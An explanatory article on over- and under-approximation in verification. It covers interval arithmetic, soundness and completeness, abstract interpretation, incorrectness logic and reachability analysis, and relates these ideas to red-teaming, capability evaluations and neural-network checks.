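# Over-approximation and under-approximation errors in AI safety methods

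## Two directions of error and what each one can prove

An over-approximation is a description of a system's behaviour that covers everything the system can do and possibly some things it can't. An under-approximation covers only things the system can do, but possibly not all of them. Computer scientists use both because an exact description usually takes too much computation and is sometimes impossible to compute. For example, an image classifier accepts more distinct pictures than anyone could feed it, and a program that runs for a year can pass through more states than any machine could store.

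Most checks on AI systems err mainly in one direction. Methods for proving mathematical claims about a neural network typically rely on an over-approximation, so they can establish that a danger is absent but raise some false alarms. Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful outputs, can establish that a danger is present because it collects real examples, but it can also miss dangers.

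### Four inferences, two of them valid

Let B be the behaviour set: everything the system can do under stated conditions, such as all outputs of a network for all allowed inputs. Let U be the set of violations, the behaviours that break the safety property in question. The system is safe, for that property and under those conditions, exactly when the two sets do not overlap:

B ∩ U = ∅

Suppose nobody can compute B, but someone has an over-approximation O and an under-approximation N, so that

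N ⊆ B ⊆ O

Four inferences now suggest themselves.

1. O does not meet U, so the system is safe. This is valid. B lies inside O, and whatever O avoids, B avoids too.
2. N meets U, so the system is unsafe. This is valid as well. Everything in N is something the system really does, so the overlap holds an actual violation, a counterexample.
3. O meets U, so the system is unsafe. This is invalid, because the overlap may consist entirely of behaviour that the approximation added.
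4. N does not meet U, so the system is safe. This is invalid, because a violation may sit in the part of B that N left out.

*UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) writes the two valid inferences as formulas for neural networks. It calls it the "unknown dilemma" when O extends outside the permitted region and nobody can tell whether the network or the approximation error is the cause. If N shows no violation either, the right verdict is "unknown".

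The invalid inferences also occur in software. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) describes how a solver can return "violated" because its over-approximated output set extends outside the permitted region, even though all the true outputs are inside it. That mistake wastes effort, but inferring safety from a search that found no violation is worse because it can lead to an unsafe system being used.

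People often have to approximate U too, because they cannot write down exactly what counts as a violation ("harmful text", for example). A proof of safety requires an approximation that contains all of U, while a demonstration of danger requires one that contains nothing outside U.

### An example small enough to check by hand

The function f(x) = x − x², for x in [0, 1], rises from 0 to 0.25 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0, so B = [0, 0.25]. We would not know B for a network with a million parameters, so we will treat it as unknown here too.

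Interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers, gives an over-approximation. Suppose x lies in [0, 1] and we want the range of x − x². Since x² also lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1]. The lower bound is the smallest value of the first range minus the largest of the second, and the upper bound is the largest minus the smallest, which gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. This range is guaranteed to contain the true range, [0, 1/4], but it is eight times as wide because the method treats x and x² as if they could vary independently. A result of −1 would require x to be 0 while x² was 1.

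The amount of slack depends on how one writes the function. In *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact*, Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Sriboonchitta evaluate the same function in the form x(1 − x) and get [0, 1]. Completing the square gives 1/4 − (x − 1/2)², where x occurs only once, so interval arithmetic returns exactly [0, 0.25]. The pyuncertainnumber documentation page *Interval dependency* runs all three versions side by side. However, Kosheleva and her co-authors prove that no reformulation of x₁³ − x₁x₂ makes these computations exact on every input range.

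For an under-approximation, simply evaluate the function at 0, 0.5 and 1. The results are 0, 0.25 and 0, so N = {0, 0.25}.

Suppose the system is unsafe if f can exceed 0.2. The interval [−1, 1] overlaps with the range above 0.2, which proves nothing. The sample at x = 0.5 gives 0.25, which proves that the system is unsafe and makes x = 0.5 a counterexample.

Now suppose a violation means that f exceeds 0.5. No sample exceeds 0.5, but this does not prove safety, and the interval still reaches 1, so neither method settles the question. The remedy is to refine (tighten) the approximation, here by cutting [0, 1] into four equal pieces and bounding f on each. On a piece [a, b], the upper bound is b − a² and the lower bound is a − b².

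| Piece of the input range | Bounds on f from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|
| [0, 0.25] | [−0.0625, 0.25] |
| [0.25, 0.5] | [0, 0.4375] |
| [0.5, 0.75] | [−0.0625, 0.5] |
| [0.75, 1] | [−0.25, 0.4375] |

The four pieces cover every allowed input and none has an upper bound above 0.5, so f never exceeds 0.5. Two pieces would not have been enough, because the upper bound on the right half is 0.75. Neural network verifiers automate this kind of splitting, which is called branch and bound.

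Splitting into n equal pieces lowers the upper bound to at most 0.25 + 1/n, so a hundred pieces are enough to prove "never above 0.26". "Never above 0.25" is also true, but no finite number of pieces can prove it, whereas completing the square proves it without splitting.

### The same thing with numbers

Often the question is about one number, w, the worst value the system can produce. An over-approximation gives an upper bound on w, and an under-approximation gives a lower bound. If the safety limit is t, an upper bound at or below t proves the system safe, and a lower bound above t proves it unsafe. If t is at or above the lower bound but below the upper bound, the result is "unknown".

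In the example, w is 0.25. Sampling happens to find this value exactly, and the unsplit interval gives an upper bound of 1, so every limit from 0.25 to just under 1 is undecided. After the interval is cut into four, the undecided limits run from 0.25 to just under 0.5. Better sampling could not have narrowed either gap, because the lower bound was already exact and only the upper bound was loose. In practice, nobody knows which of the two bounds is loose. A bound can also be true but useless, in which case it is called vacuous. For example, "f lies between minus infinity and infinity" over-approximates any function.

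### Sound, complete, and why the words trade places

A verifier is a procedure that takes a system and a property and returns "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "safe", and complete if it returns "safe" whenever the property holds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses these definitions. Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone, because a verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "safe" is complete.

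Liu and his co-authors define completeness more strictly, requiring that the solver never return "unknown" and that every "violated" be correct. A tool that proves every safe system safe and answers "unknown" for all the others is complete by Szász and colleagues' definition but not by Liu's, so it helps to check which definition a paper uses.

Interval arithmetic that returns "safe" only when its interval avoids U, and "unknown" otherwise, is sound. It is not complete, as the unsplit interval showed for the limit 0.5.

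A less obvious case is the search for adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. Suppose a tool returns "safe" whenever the search finds nothing. Szász and colleagues point out that this makes the tool complete but not sound, provided the search runs on the network as deployed. A safe network has no adversarial inputs, so the search finds none and the tool correctly returns "safe". But the tool also returns "safe" for every unsafe network on which the search fails. In the small example, a tool that tried only x = 0 and x = 1 would certify that f never exceeds 0.2. If the tool instead returned "unknown" when the search found nothing, it would be sound but would never certify anything.

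Program analysts who look for bugs often use "sound" and "complete" the other way round. Smaragdakis explains why in *From Soundiness to Soundness*. An analysis is sound if its claim implies the truth, and complete if the truth implies its claim. A bug finder's claim, that an error is present, is the negation of a verifier's claim, that errors are absent, so the two properties swap. He therefore remarks that a sound verifier is a complete bug finder. If everything the verifier does not certify is treated as a warning, the warnings include every real bug, along with an unknown number of false alarms. A testing tool that attaches a real failing run to each report is a sound but incomplete bug finder.

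Some researchers think verification should focus on finding bugs. Reid (2020), in *The soundness of bugs is what matters (position statement)*, summarises a one-page 2005 paper by Patrice Godefroid that makes this case. It argues that most verification research aims to find defects, so it should look for "sound bugs", ones that can actually happen, and switch from over-approximation to under-approximation. That is good advice for a team with a backlog of defects to fix, but it does not help someone who has to show that no defect remains.

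If the claim is "safe" and every other answer counts as a warning, a sound verifier produces no misses and a complete one produces no false alarms. *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) tested Boogie, a program verifier on which other verification tools build, by generating about three million random programs and comparing Boogie's verdicts with those of an executable model of the language. Boogie passed no incorrect program, but it rejected 65,347 correct ones, about 20% of all the correct programs. Many of those rejections seemed to stem less from weak reasoning than from missing annotations, the hints a verifier expects from the programmer. The 20% also does not carry over to ordinary use, because random programs differ from the ones people write. Finding no misses in these tests is evidence that Boogie is sound, but does not prove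 it.

If a statistician tests the hypothesis "the system is safe", a false alarm is a type I error (rejecting a true hypothesis) and a miss is a type II error (failing to reject a false one). The labels switch if the assessor starts from "the system is unsafe" and demands evidence to the contrary. Statisticians accept both errors at some chosen rate, often 5% for type I, but a sound method must have no misses for any system it covers.

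### Direction belongs to the claim

The same evidence that puts an upper bound of 2% on the chance that a model leaks a password also puts a lower bound of 98% on the chance that it does not. Rounding up is cautious when estimating a risk but reckless when estimating a safety margin, so calling an estimate "conservative" is meaningless without saying what it estimates.

The same capability test result can underestimate what a model can do and overestimate how safe it is. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 hacking tasks. It can do at least those 30, and perhaps more with better prompting or more attempts, so 30 may be an underestimate. Someone who reports the other 70 tasks as beyond the model's reach may therefore overestimate its safety.

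Claims that a system *can* do something also reverse the roles of O and N. For example, one real halting run proves the claim that an operator can halt a robot from some starting state, so an under-approximation that contains such a run is enough. A halting run found only in an over-approximation does not prove the claim, because the run may be spurious. But if the over-approximation contains no halting run, the claim is false.

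A tool's output does not always show whether it is an over-approximation or an under-approximation. For example, a program analyser may list the functions that a line of code calls. The list has to be an over-approximation to support the claim that no other functions are ever called, and an under-approximation to support the claim that all the listed functions really are called. Smaragdakis observes that the claim often exists "only in the mind of its user".

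### Estimates that can be wrong either way

O and N are one-sided, meaning that their users know in which direction they can be wrong. Many numbers in AI safety have no such guarantee. A benchmark score of 97% may be above or below the model's success rate in use, and a classifier's estimated probability that a text is harmful may be too high or too low.

A sample can support a one-sided statement if one accepts some probability of being wrong. If 300 independent tests show no failure, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 1%. This holds only if the tests resemble the conditions of use, which is usually doubtful for an AI system. Liang and colleagues' tool can produce either proof of a violation or an estimate. It explores randomly chosen parts of a network's output region, and any violation it finds there is real. If it finds none before its budget runs out, it reports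 that the property holds with a certain "confidence level". That figure is the share of sampled outputs that fall inside the region spanned by the explored parts, so it measures the search's coverage rather than the probability that the network is safe.

Mixing the two directions also removes the guarantee. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) notes that an unsound analysis may over-approximate some executions of a program and under-approximate others. For example, an analyser that ignores code loaded while the program runs and over-approximates everything else can both raise false alarms and miss bugs. Its designers can restore a one-sided guarantee by limiting the claim to programs that load no such code.

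One reason to accept two-sided error is that requiring soundness can greatly increase the total number of mistakes. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies programs that learn to check step-by-step reasoning, starting from a finite list of candidate checking rules. If the list has 1,024 rules and one is correct, a learner that follows the majority of the remaining rules can discard at least half of them after each mistake, so it makes at most about ten mistakes. A sound learner must never accept bad reasoning, so it accepts a step only when every remaining rule does. Each wrongful rejection may eliminate just one rule, so in the worst case it makes 1,023 mistakes. These are all false alarms, though, so the sound learner may still be the better choice where accepting one error would be catastrophic.

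### Why nobody simply computes B

No procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will reach a bug. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it finishes. If we add a bug after a program's last line, the program reaches that bug exactly when the original code finishes, so detecting the bug would mean deciding whether that code finishes. This is why, as *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder* (2023) states, a bug finder cannot both find every bug and always terminate.

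Neural networks of a fixed size are easier to check, but still hard. The usual case is the ReLU network, in which each unit outputs its input or zero, whichever is larger, and so has two modes. Once every unit's mode is fixed, checking whether the network can produce a violation is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But 60 units have more than a quintillion combinations of modes. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) uses the linear program for fixed modes to close a gap in an earlier proof that the problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are quick to check. The problem is also NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that it remains NP-complete even when no layer has more than four units.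 If the network's output feeds back into its input with no limit on the number of rounds, the problem becomes undecidable, as it is for programs.

The two directions of error match an asymmetry in the class NP. When someone finds an input that causes a violation, anyone can check it by running the network once. A safe network is not guaranteed to have a short proof of its safety.

These results concern worst cases, and exact verifiers do settle many practical questions, although Liang and his co-authors report that exact verification of small networks can take hours or days. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that the trade-off also applies to AI alignment, where no verification framework can be sound, complete and fast for every system and every specification. Many individual specifications may still be easy to check,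 but the theorem rules out a universal method, so designers of general verifiers have to choose which property to give up, and most give up completeness.

The table shows which direction of error each main family of methods allows. Interpretability, the attempt to explain a network from its internal workings, is the hardest to classify because its claims can err in both directions. A circuit is a part of a network's computation that researchers claim produces a given behaviour, and it can include parts that do nothing and leave out parts that matter. The terms "sound" and "complete" also have different meanings here. According to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026), in formal work on explanations "sound" means that an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and "complete" means that it captures everything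 necessary in that reasoning.

| Method family | What it approximates | Which way it errs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, red-teaming, adversarial search | The behaviour set, from inside | Misses | A violation exists |
| Program analysis that aims to prove absence of errors | All possible runs of a program, from outside | False alarms | No run breaks the property |
| Reachability analysis of moving systems | All states the system can reach, usually from outside | False alarms | The system never enters a forbidden region |
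| Proved bounds for neural networks | All outputs for the allowed inputs, from outside | False alarms | No allowed input causes a violation |
| Exact verification | Nothing, for the mathematical model of the system | Neither way, but it may not finish | Safety or a violation |
| Circuit claims | The computation behind a behaviour | Either way | Neither safety nor danger without further argument |
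| Dangerous capability evaluations | What a model can do, from inside | Misses: capability comes out too low | The model has the capability |
| Monitors at run time | Harm in the runs that actually occur, as an imperfect detector scores it | Either way | A violation occurred, once someone confirms the alarm |
| Statistical estimates | A rate or an average | Either way | A bound at a stated confidence, if the sample resembles use |

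## How program analysis reasons with each kind of approximation

Program analysts work out what a program can do by examining its code instead of running it on every input. Since the late 1960s, most of their theory has been about proving that programs contain no errors, which requires an over-approximation. The theory of proving that an error is real is much newer, and reversing the older theory is not enough to produce it.

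### Running a program on ranges instead of numbers

Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, gave over-approximation a general theory. An abstract interpreter runs a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves, much as interval arithmetic ran x − x² on the whole range [0, 1]. It works like this:

1. The designer chooses a limited stock of descriptions, known as an abstract domain. It might consist of signs (negative, zero, positive, unknown) or of intervals.
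2. The designer replaces each operation by one on descriptions, which must cover every result the real operation could give. A positive number times a negative one is negative. A positive number plus a negative one has an unknown sign, because 5 − 3 and 3 − 5 come out differently.
3. Where the program could take either of two branches, the interpreter follows both and merges the results into one description that covers them. Merging [0, 0] with [4, 4] gives [0, 4], which also lets in 1, 2 and 3.
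4. In a loop, the interpreter repeats the body until the description stops growing. So as not to wait a billion rounds, it can replace a bound that keeps growing by infinity, a shortcut known as widening.

Each step of an over-approximating analysis covers everything the program could do at that point, so the final description covers every real outcome. It may also include outcomes that can't happen. Suppose a program takes the absolute value of a number in [n, m]. The interval from 0 to the larger of |n| and |m| always contains the answer, but this rule turns [1, 1] into [0, 1]. A more precise rule leaves intervals of positive numbers unchanged.

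Ascari, Bruni and Gori (2022), in *Limits and difficulties in the design of under-approximation abstract domains*, show how a false alarm arises in a short loop, which amounts to this:

```
i = 0;
while (i < 5) {
    a = 1000 / (2*i);
    b = 100 / (2*i - 5);
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The variable i starts at 0 and keeps growing, so widening gives [0, ∞] at the top of the loop, and the test i < 5 restricts this to [0, 4] inside the loop. The interpreter then computes [0, 8] for 2i and [−5, 3] for 2i − 5. Both intervals contain 0, so it warns twice about a possible division by zero. The first warning is correct, because the program divides by zero on the first iteration, when i = 0. The second is a false alarm, because 2i − 5 only takes the values −5, −3, −1, 1 and 3.

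Tracking the sign of each number would work no better here than tracking its interval. An interpreter that also recorded whether each number is odd or even would drop the false alarm and keep the true one, but it would still raise false alarms on other programs. Counterexample-guided refinement automates the search for the detail needed to rule out a false alarm.

### What false alarms do to a tool's users

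Suppose an analyser raises 200 warnings, 10 of which are real bugs, and a programmer needs 15 minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 50 hours, or five hours for every real bug. A programmer who gives up after the first 20 warnings will miss most of the real bugs, even though the analyser reported all of them.

The slides *Program analysis* (Bruni and Gori, 2024) describe how Facebook tried to avoid false alarms in its analysis tools. Its programmers submitted more than 100,000 changes a week, and the tools' designers followed the rule "do not spam the developers!" The designers wanted reports within 15 minutes, no manual annotations, and a theorem that the tool raises no false alarms under certain assumptions.

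Some people tolerate false alarms. In *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives*, O'Callahan (2017) recalls that when he was a student, the conventional wisdom was that nobody would use a tool with a high false alarm rate. He thought this had changed in some fields, and he quotes a description of a very expensive tool that misses obvious bugs and flags correct code, both apparently at random, but is still worth its price for what it does catch. This fits the arithmetic above, since five hours is a short time to spend on finding a bug that would have let an attacker in. All of this evidence comes from practitioners' experience, and none of it measures how many developers abandon a tool at a given false alarm rate.

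### Hoare triples and incorrectness triples

Tony Hoare's logic of 1969 makes claims of the form {p} c {q}. Here c is a piece of code, and p and q describe states, meaning the values of all the variables at one moment. The triple says that if c starts in a state satisfying p and finishes, the final state satisfies q. Peter O'Hearn, then at Facebook, introduced its counterpart, [p] c [q], in *Incorrectness logic* (2020), building on work from 2011 by Edsko de Vries and Vasileios Koutavas. This triple says that c can reach every state in q from some state in p. If post(c, p) is the set of final states that c can reach from p, the definitions are:

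{p} c {q} holds when post(c, p) ⊆ q

[p] c [q] holds when q ⊆ post(c, p)

So q is an over-approximation in Hoare's triple and an under-approximation in O'Hearn's. Bruni and Gori illustrate the difference with the code "if x is even, set y to 42", starting from y = 0. The code can end with x even and y = 42, or with x odd and y = 0.

- {y = 0} c {y = 42 or y = 0} is valid, because it leaves out no final state.
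- {y = 0} c {y = 42 and x is even} is invalid, because it leaves out the runs where x is odd.
- [y = 0] c [y = 42 and x is even] is valid, because the code can reach all of these states.
- [y = 0] c [y = 42] is invalid, because it includes x = 1 with y = 42, which the code never produces.

Both logics have a "rule of consequence" for deriving new triples from old ones, but the two rules change p and q in opposite directions. Hoare logic's rule allows a larger q, because a larger set still contains every final state, and a smaller p. Incorrectness logic's rule allows a smaller q, because every state in the smaller set is still reachable, and a larger p. At the extreme, both rules give true but useless triples: "c ends in some state or other" in Hoare logic, and "c can reach every state in the empty set" in incorrectness logic.

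Shrinking q makes large-scale bug hunting practical. If a program has a thousand paths, the analyst may drop 990 of them and still trust any bug found on the other ten, as long as the analysis of those ten stays exact. A proof that the program has no bugs must account for every path, but it can approximate what happens on each one by replacing exact values with intervals.

Bruni and Gori use a realistic example from a 2020 paper by Azalea Raad and colleagues. A C++ program stores a pointer to an element of a resizable array, appends another element to the array, and then reads through the pointer. If the array was full, appending moves it to new memory, and the pointer still points to the old memory, which has been freed. To prove the bug exists, an analyser needs to consider only the path on which the array moves. Pulse, Facebook's bug finder, reports this error. A proof that the code is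 safe would have to cover both paths.

A proof about a loop in Hoare logic requires an invariant, a description that holds however many times the loop runs. The invariant over-approximates the loop's behavior. A bug hunter can follow the loop for two or three rounds and stop. This misses a bug that appears only in round 242, unless they prove a pattern such as "after n rounds, x can equal n", which lets them reason about round 242 without stepping through the earlier rounds.

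O'Hearn also proved that the two kinds of triple constrain each other. Suppose [u] c [u′] holds and u lies inside p. If u′ contains even one state outside q, then {p} c {q} is false. This is the familiar counterexample argument, applied to sets of states. So if a verifier and a bug finder produce contradictory results about the same code, either one of them is faulty or they use different definitions of what the code does.

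### Why the two sides are not mirror images

Reversing one inclusion sign in the definition of Hoare's triple gives O'Hearn's, but the same program instructions affect over-approximation and under-approximation differently.

Hoare's rule for assignment fails in incorrectness logic. To find what must hold before "x := 42" for x = y to hold afterwards, the rule replaces x with 42, which gives 42 = y. The Hoare triple {y = 42} x := 42 {x = y} is valid, but the incorrectness triple [y = 42] x := 42 [x = y] is not, because the state x = 3, y = 3 satisfies x = y and the code cannot reach it.

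Losing information harms an under-approximating analyser more than an over-approximating one. If an over-approximating analyser has lost track of x, it records that x may have any value, and the next instruction, x := 0, restores full precision. An under-approximating analyser that has lost track of x is left with the empty set, meaning that it cannot identify any state that certainly reaches this line. The instruction x := 0 does not help, because showing that the line produces x = 0 requires evidence that some run reaches it. The set then usually stays empty for the rest of the path.

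Ascari and colleagues show this happening in a program whose author wrote x ≠ 0 but meant x > 0:

```
if (x != 0)
    while (x < 10) { y = 7 / x; x = x + 1; }
```

If x starts at −1, the first round sets it to 0 and the second divides by it. An analysis can miss this bug if its domain consists of the empty set and all intervals containing 0 or 1. The analysis starts with [−1, 10], which here means that x really can take all those values. The test x ≠ 0 removes 0. The largest set in the domain that fits inside the remaining values is [1, 10], so the analysis loses −1, the one value that triggers the bug. Adding 1 then leaves only values from 2 upwards. No interval in the domain fits inside those, so the analysis returns the empty set and gives no warning.

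A cleverer domain would handle this program, but the same paper proves that no reasonably small domain avoids the problem in general. It calls an operation non-emptying if the analysis returns a nonempty set whenever the domain can describe part of the input set and part of the true output set. The theorem covers integer domains that can describe at least one number exactly and have no more descriptions than there are integers. No such domain makes every operation of the form "add n" non-emptying.

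The proof is short if the domain can describe {0}. An under-approximating domain needs a largest describable set inside any given set, so any union of describable sets, even of infinitely many, must be describable. If infinitely many pairs {0, k} were describable, all their unions would be too, and there are more of these unions than integers. So only finitely many of the pairs {0, k} are describable.

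For such a k, suppose x can be 0 or k. The largest describable set inside {0, k} is {0}, because if {k} were describable, {0, k} would be too. When the program subtracts k, the real values become −k and 0. The domain can describe {0}, but the analysis had kept only the original value 0, which is now −k. To avoid the empty set, {−k} must be describable. The same argument applies to infinitely many k, so infinitely many single-number sets are describable, along with all their unions. This is again too many describable sets, which is a contradiction.

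Both assumptions are reasonable. A domain that cannot describe {0} loses all information at the instruction x := 0, and the limit on size means a description takes about as much memory as a number. Ascari and colleagues prove a similar result for the finite integers that real machines use. They also find exceptions. For example, a domain of five small sets is enough for a program that only subtracts 1 or 2, but the construction soon becomes too large with more operations.

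O'Hearn had asked whether abstract interpretation could guide the design of bug finders as it does for verifiers. The theorem suggests that it cannot in its usual form, with a small fixed domain and a best description for every set. The theorem does not rule out bug finders that work differently. Tools based on incorrectness logic keep a list of separate cases and discard some when the list grows too long, and the paper suggests trying the same in abstract interpretation.

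### "This failure is reachable" and "some run from here fails"

Because incorrectness logic allows p to grow, a valid triple can include starting states that never lead to the error. Such a triple proves that the bug exists but may be little help in reproducing it. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (Ascari, Bruni and colleagues, 2023) introduces a logic for identifying starting states that can lead to the error. Its triple ⟨⟨p⟩⟩ c ⟨⟨q⟩⟩ means that from every state in p, at least one run of c ends in q.

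Suppose the code c is "if x is even and y is odd, set z to 42", and z = 42 is an error. The incorrectness triple [z = 11] c [z = 42 and x is even and y is odd] is valid because the code can reach every state described in the second bracket from some state where z = 11. But z = 11 is useless as a bug report, because the code doesn't reach the error when it starts from z = 11, x = 0 and y = 0. In Sufficient Incorrectness Logic, z = 11 is not a valid starting condition for this error, but "x is even and y is odd" is, because every state that satisfies it leads to the error.

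If the code first sets x to a random integer, the triple ⟨⟨x is even and y is odd⟩⟩ c ⟨⟨z = 42⟩⟩ remains valid because x may be even, but the corresponding Hoare triple becomes false because x may also be odd. The two kinds of triple are equivalent for deterministic programs that always terminate.

*Revealing Sources of (Memory) Errors via Backward Analysis*, by Ascari, Bruni and colleagues (revised version, 2025), arranges four logics in a grid. The fourth, Necessary Conditions, comes from Patrick Cousot and colleagues, who wanted to reject only inputs from which a program is bound to fail.

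| | Claim about final states | Claim about starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | Hoare logic: every final state reachable from p is in q | Necessary Conditions: every starting state that can reach q is in p |
| Under-approximation | Incorrectness logic: every state in q is reachable from p | Sufficient Incorrectness Logic: every state in p can reach q |

In Sufficient Incorrectness Logic, as in Hoare logic, one may shrink the set of starting states p and enlarge the set of final states q. An analyst can therefore save work by dropping starting states instead of final ones, and can reason backwards from an error to inputs that cause it. If p can include every state, the bug can occur however the rest of the program uses the code. Ascari and colleagues note that when a tool reports bugs, programmers are more likely to fix these than others.

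The distinction also applies to red-teaming. If a tester asks a chatbot a gardening question and gets instructions for making a poison, this proves that at least one gardening question can produce those instructions, in the sense of an incorrectness triple. It does not prove that every gardening question can, as Sufficient Incorrectness Logic would require. Because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, even that stronger claim would be true if each question produced the instructions only once in a million attempts.

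### Analysers that are sound except where they are not

The over-approximating analysers described so far cover every run of the program, but most analysers for ordinary software don't. In *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015), Livshits, Sridharan and eight colleagues reported that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool without deliberate unsound choices. Their claim did not cover methods that check a program piece by piece, such as type systems.

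A few language features make sound analysis difficult. JavaScript's eval runs a piece of text as code, and the text may not exist until the program is running. Java's reflection lets a program pick a class by name while it runs. When an instruction loads whichever class a string names, the sound assumption is that it could load any possible class, which Smaragdakis considers too imprecise to use. That assumption also slows the analyser down, because it has to track an enormous number of possibilities that never happen. Many tools therefore cover ordinary code soundly but treat eval as if it did nothing unless they can work out the text.

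Livshits and colleagues call such tools "soundy", partly for honesty's sake. Many published analyses claimed to be sound and mentioned the exceptions in passing, if at all, so outsiders believed in a guarantee that did not exist. The word also distinguishes a tool with a short, known list of gaps from one whose designers never thought about soundness. And many uses, such as code completion and general bug finding, can tolerate some misses.

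If one of these tools ignores eval or reflection and raises no warnings about a program that uses them, it has proved nothing about the program as a whole. The best argument for still calling the tool sound is that every proof has assumptions, and a guarantee limited to programs without eval is still a guarantee. That argument fails when hardly any program meets the condition. According to the same statement, very few JavaScript programs above a certain size avoid eval altogether, and ignoring reflection can hide much of a Java program from the analyser. "Soundy" is a better word for such a tool, but only if its gaps are listed.

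The ten researchers also wanted designers to compare an analyser's results with what programs do when they run. Smaragdakis uses the term "empirical soundness" for the goal of measuring how much an analyser misses and bringing that figure close to zero. If test runs of a program make 1,000 different function calls and the analyser's list lacks 30 of them, the analyser has missed at least 30 calls, and possibly more, because the tests are themselves an under-approximation.

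People who control how the code is written can also restrict the programs instead of weakening the guarantee. Cousot notes in *Abstract Interpretation*, an online overview of the field, that industry has used analysers with few or no false alarms for particular families of programs. One of the best known, Astrée, has proved that millions of lines of safety-critical C are free of run-time errors.

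## Reachability analysis of systems that move through time

A program's state changes one instruction at a time, but a drone's state, a list of numbers such as its position, speed and tilt, changes continuously. Engineers use reachability analysis to find every state that a continuously changing system can reach from a given set of starting states, under any gusts or other disturbances within stated limits. If none of those states is forbidden, the system is safe.

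Simulation gives a partial answer with little computation. An engineer picks a starting state, computes where the system goes from there, and repeats this a thousand times. These runs under-approximate the system's behaviour, so they can miss a crash that happens only from a starting state between two tested ones. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) surveys the main family of methods for computing the over-approximation that a safety proof needs. As with programs, an exact answer is often impossible to compute, even if the velocity only switches between constant values.

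### Pushing a whole set through time

A controlled system has two parts. The plant is the physical thing, and it obeys an equation ẋ = f(x, u), which gives the rate of change of the state x under the command u. The controller, here a neural network, reads the state at fixed intervals, say every 0.1 seconds, and holds its command until the next reading. A reachability tool encloses every trajectory as follows:

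1. It starts from a set of states, such as "position between 10 and 11 metres, speed between 30 and 30.2 metres per second".
2. It bounds the commands that the network could give for any state in the set, using the methods for single networks that the next section covers.
3. It bounds all the states that the plant could pass through before the next reading under any of those commands.
4. It encloses the result in a shape simple enough to store, and checks whether this shape overlaps the forbidden region.
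5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 from the new set until the time limit.

If no enclosure overlaps the forbidden region, no run enters that region within the time limit. To prove that every run reaches a goal, the tool must show that at some moment the whole enclosure lies inside the goal.

The simplest shape is a box, which gives a range for each variable. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of arrows g₁, …, gₚ, called generators. It contains every point c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ in which each αᵢ lies between −1 and 1. In the plane, two generators give a parallelogram and three can give a hexagon. A tool can rotate or stretch a zonotope exactly just by rotating or stretching its centre and generators. To add the effect of a disturbance, it appends more generators.

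Zonotopes are convex, so they fit a banana-shaped set badly. A Taylor model can represent curved sets because it consists of a polynomial plus a small error interval. For example, x − x³/6 approximates sin x to within one ten-millionth for x between −0.1 and 0.1. A Taylor model also preserves the dependence between x and x², which interval arithmetic lost when bounding x − x².

### The wrapping effect

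Suppose a system rotates its state by 45° at each step, and the starting set is the box [−1, 1]². After one step the true set is the same square rotated by 45°, with its corners √2 from the centre. A tool that stores only axis-aligned boxes has to enclose it in a box of half-width √2, which has twice the area. At the next step the tool rotates this larger box, including the padding, and encloses it again, so the half-width grows by a factor of √2 at each step.

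| Steps | True set | Half-width of the enclosure | Area of the enclosure relative to the true set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original box | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Box on its corner | 1.41 | 2 |
| 2 | Original box | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | Original box | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | Original box | 16 | 256 |

After eight steps the system has made one full turn and the true set is back where it began, but the enclosure has 256 times its area. Engineers call this growth the wrapping effect. Shorter steps make it worse in this example. Making the same full turn in 360 rotations of 1° gives a half-width of about 480. Althoff and colleagues note that when a tool simplifies its shape at every step, shorter time steps generally stop reducing the error.

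A zonotope avoids the wrapping effect in this example. Its two generators rotate with the box, and eight rotations bring them back to where they started. But if a disturbance adds two generators at each step, the zonotope has 2,002 generators after a thousand steps, and the total computation grows with the square of the number of steps. Tools therefore replace a zonotope that has many generators with an enclosing one that has fewer, which brings the wrapping effect back.

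If the dynamics are linear, a tool can avoid both problems. It moves the starting set forward without the disturbances, computes the effect of each step's disturbance separately, and adds that effect to a running sum that never has to be transformed again. Althoff and Krogh point out that the wrapping effect can always be avoided for such a system, but its exact reachable set still cannot be computed in general.

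This method fails for nonlinear systems, where the effects of the initial state and the disturbance don't add. Many tools instead approximate the dynamics with a linear system and add a bound on the error. The bound grows with the size of the set, so a loose enclosure at one step makes the next one looser. The usual remedy is to refine the analysis by splitting the initial set.

### A stable controller that looks unstable

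An enclosure also grows when a tool does not track how the command depends on the state. Suppose a controller reads a position x and commands the move u = −x/2, so that x halves at every step. From [−1, 1], the true range after ten steps is about [−0.001, 0.001]. Now suppose one tool bounds the controller, another bounds the plant, and they exchange only intervals. The first tool bounds u by [−0.5, 0.5]. The second adds this to [−1, 1] and gets [−1.5, 1.5], because the interval for u does not record that u is negative whenever x is positive. After ten steps, the enclosure is about [−58, 58].

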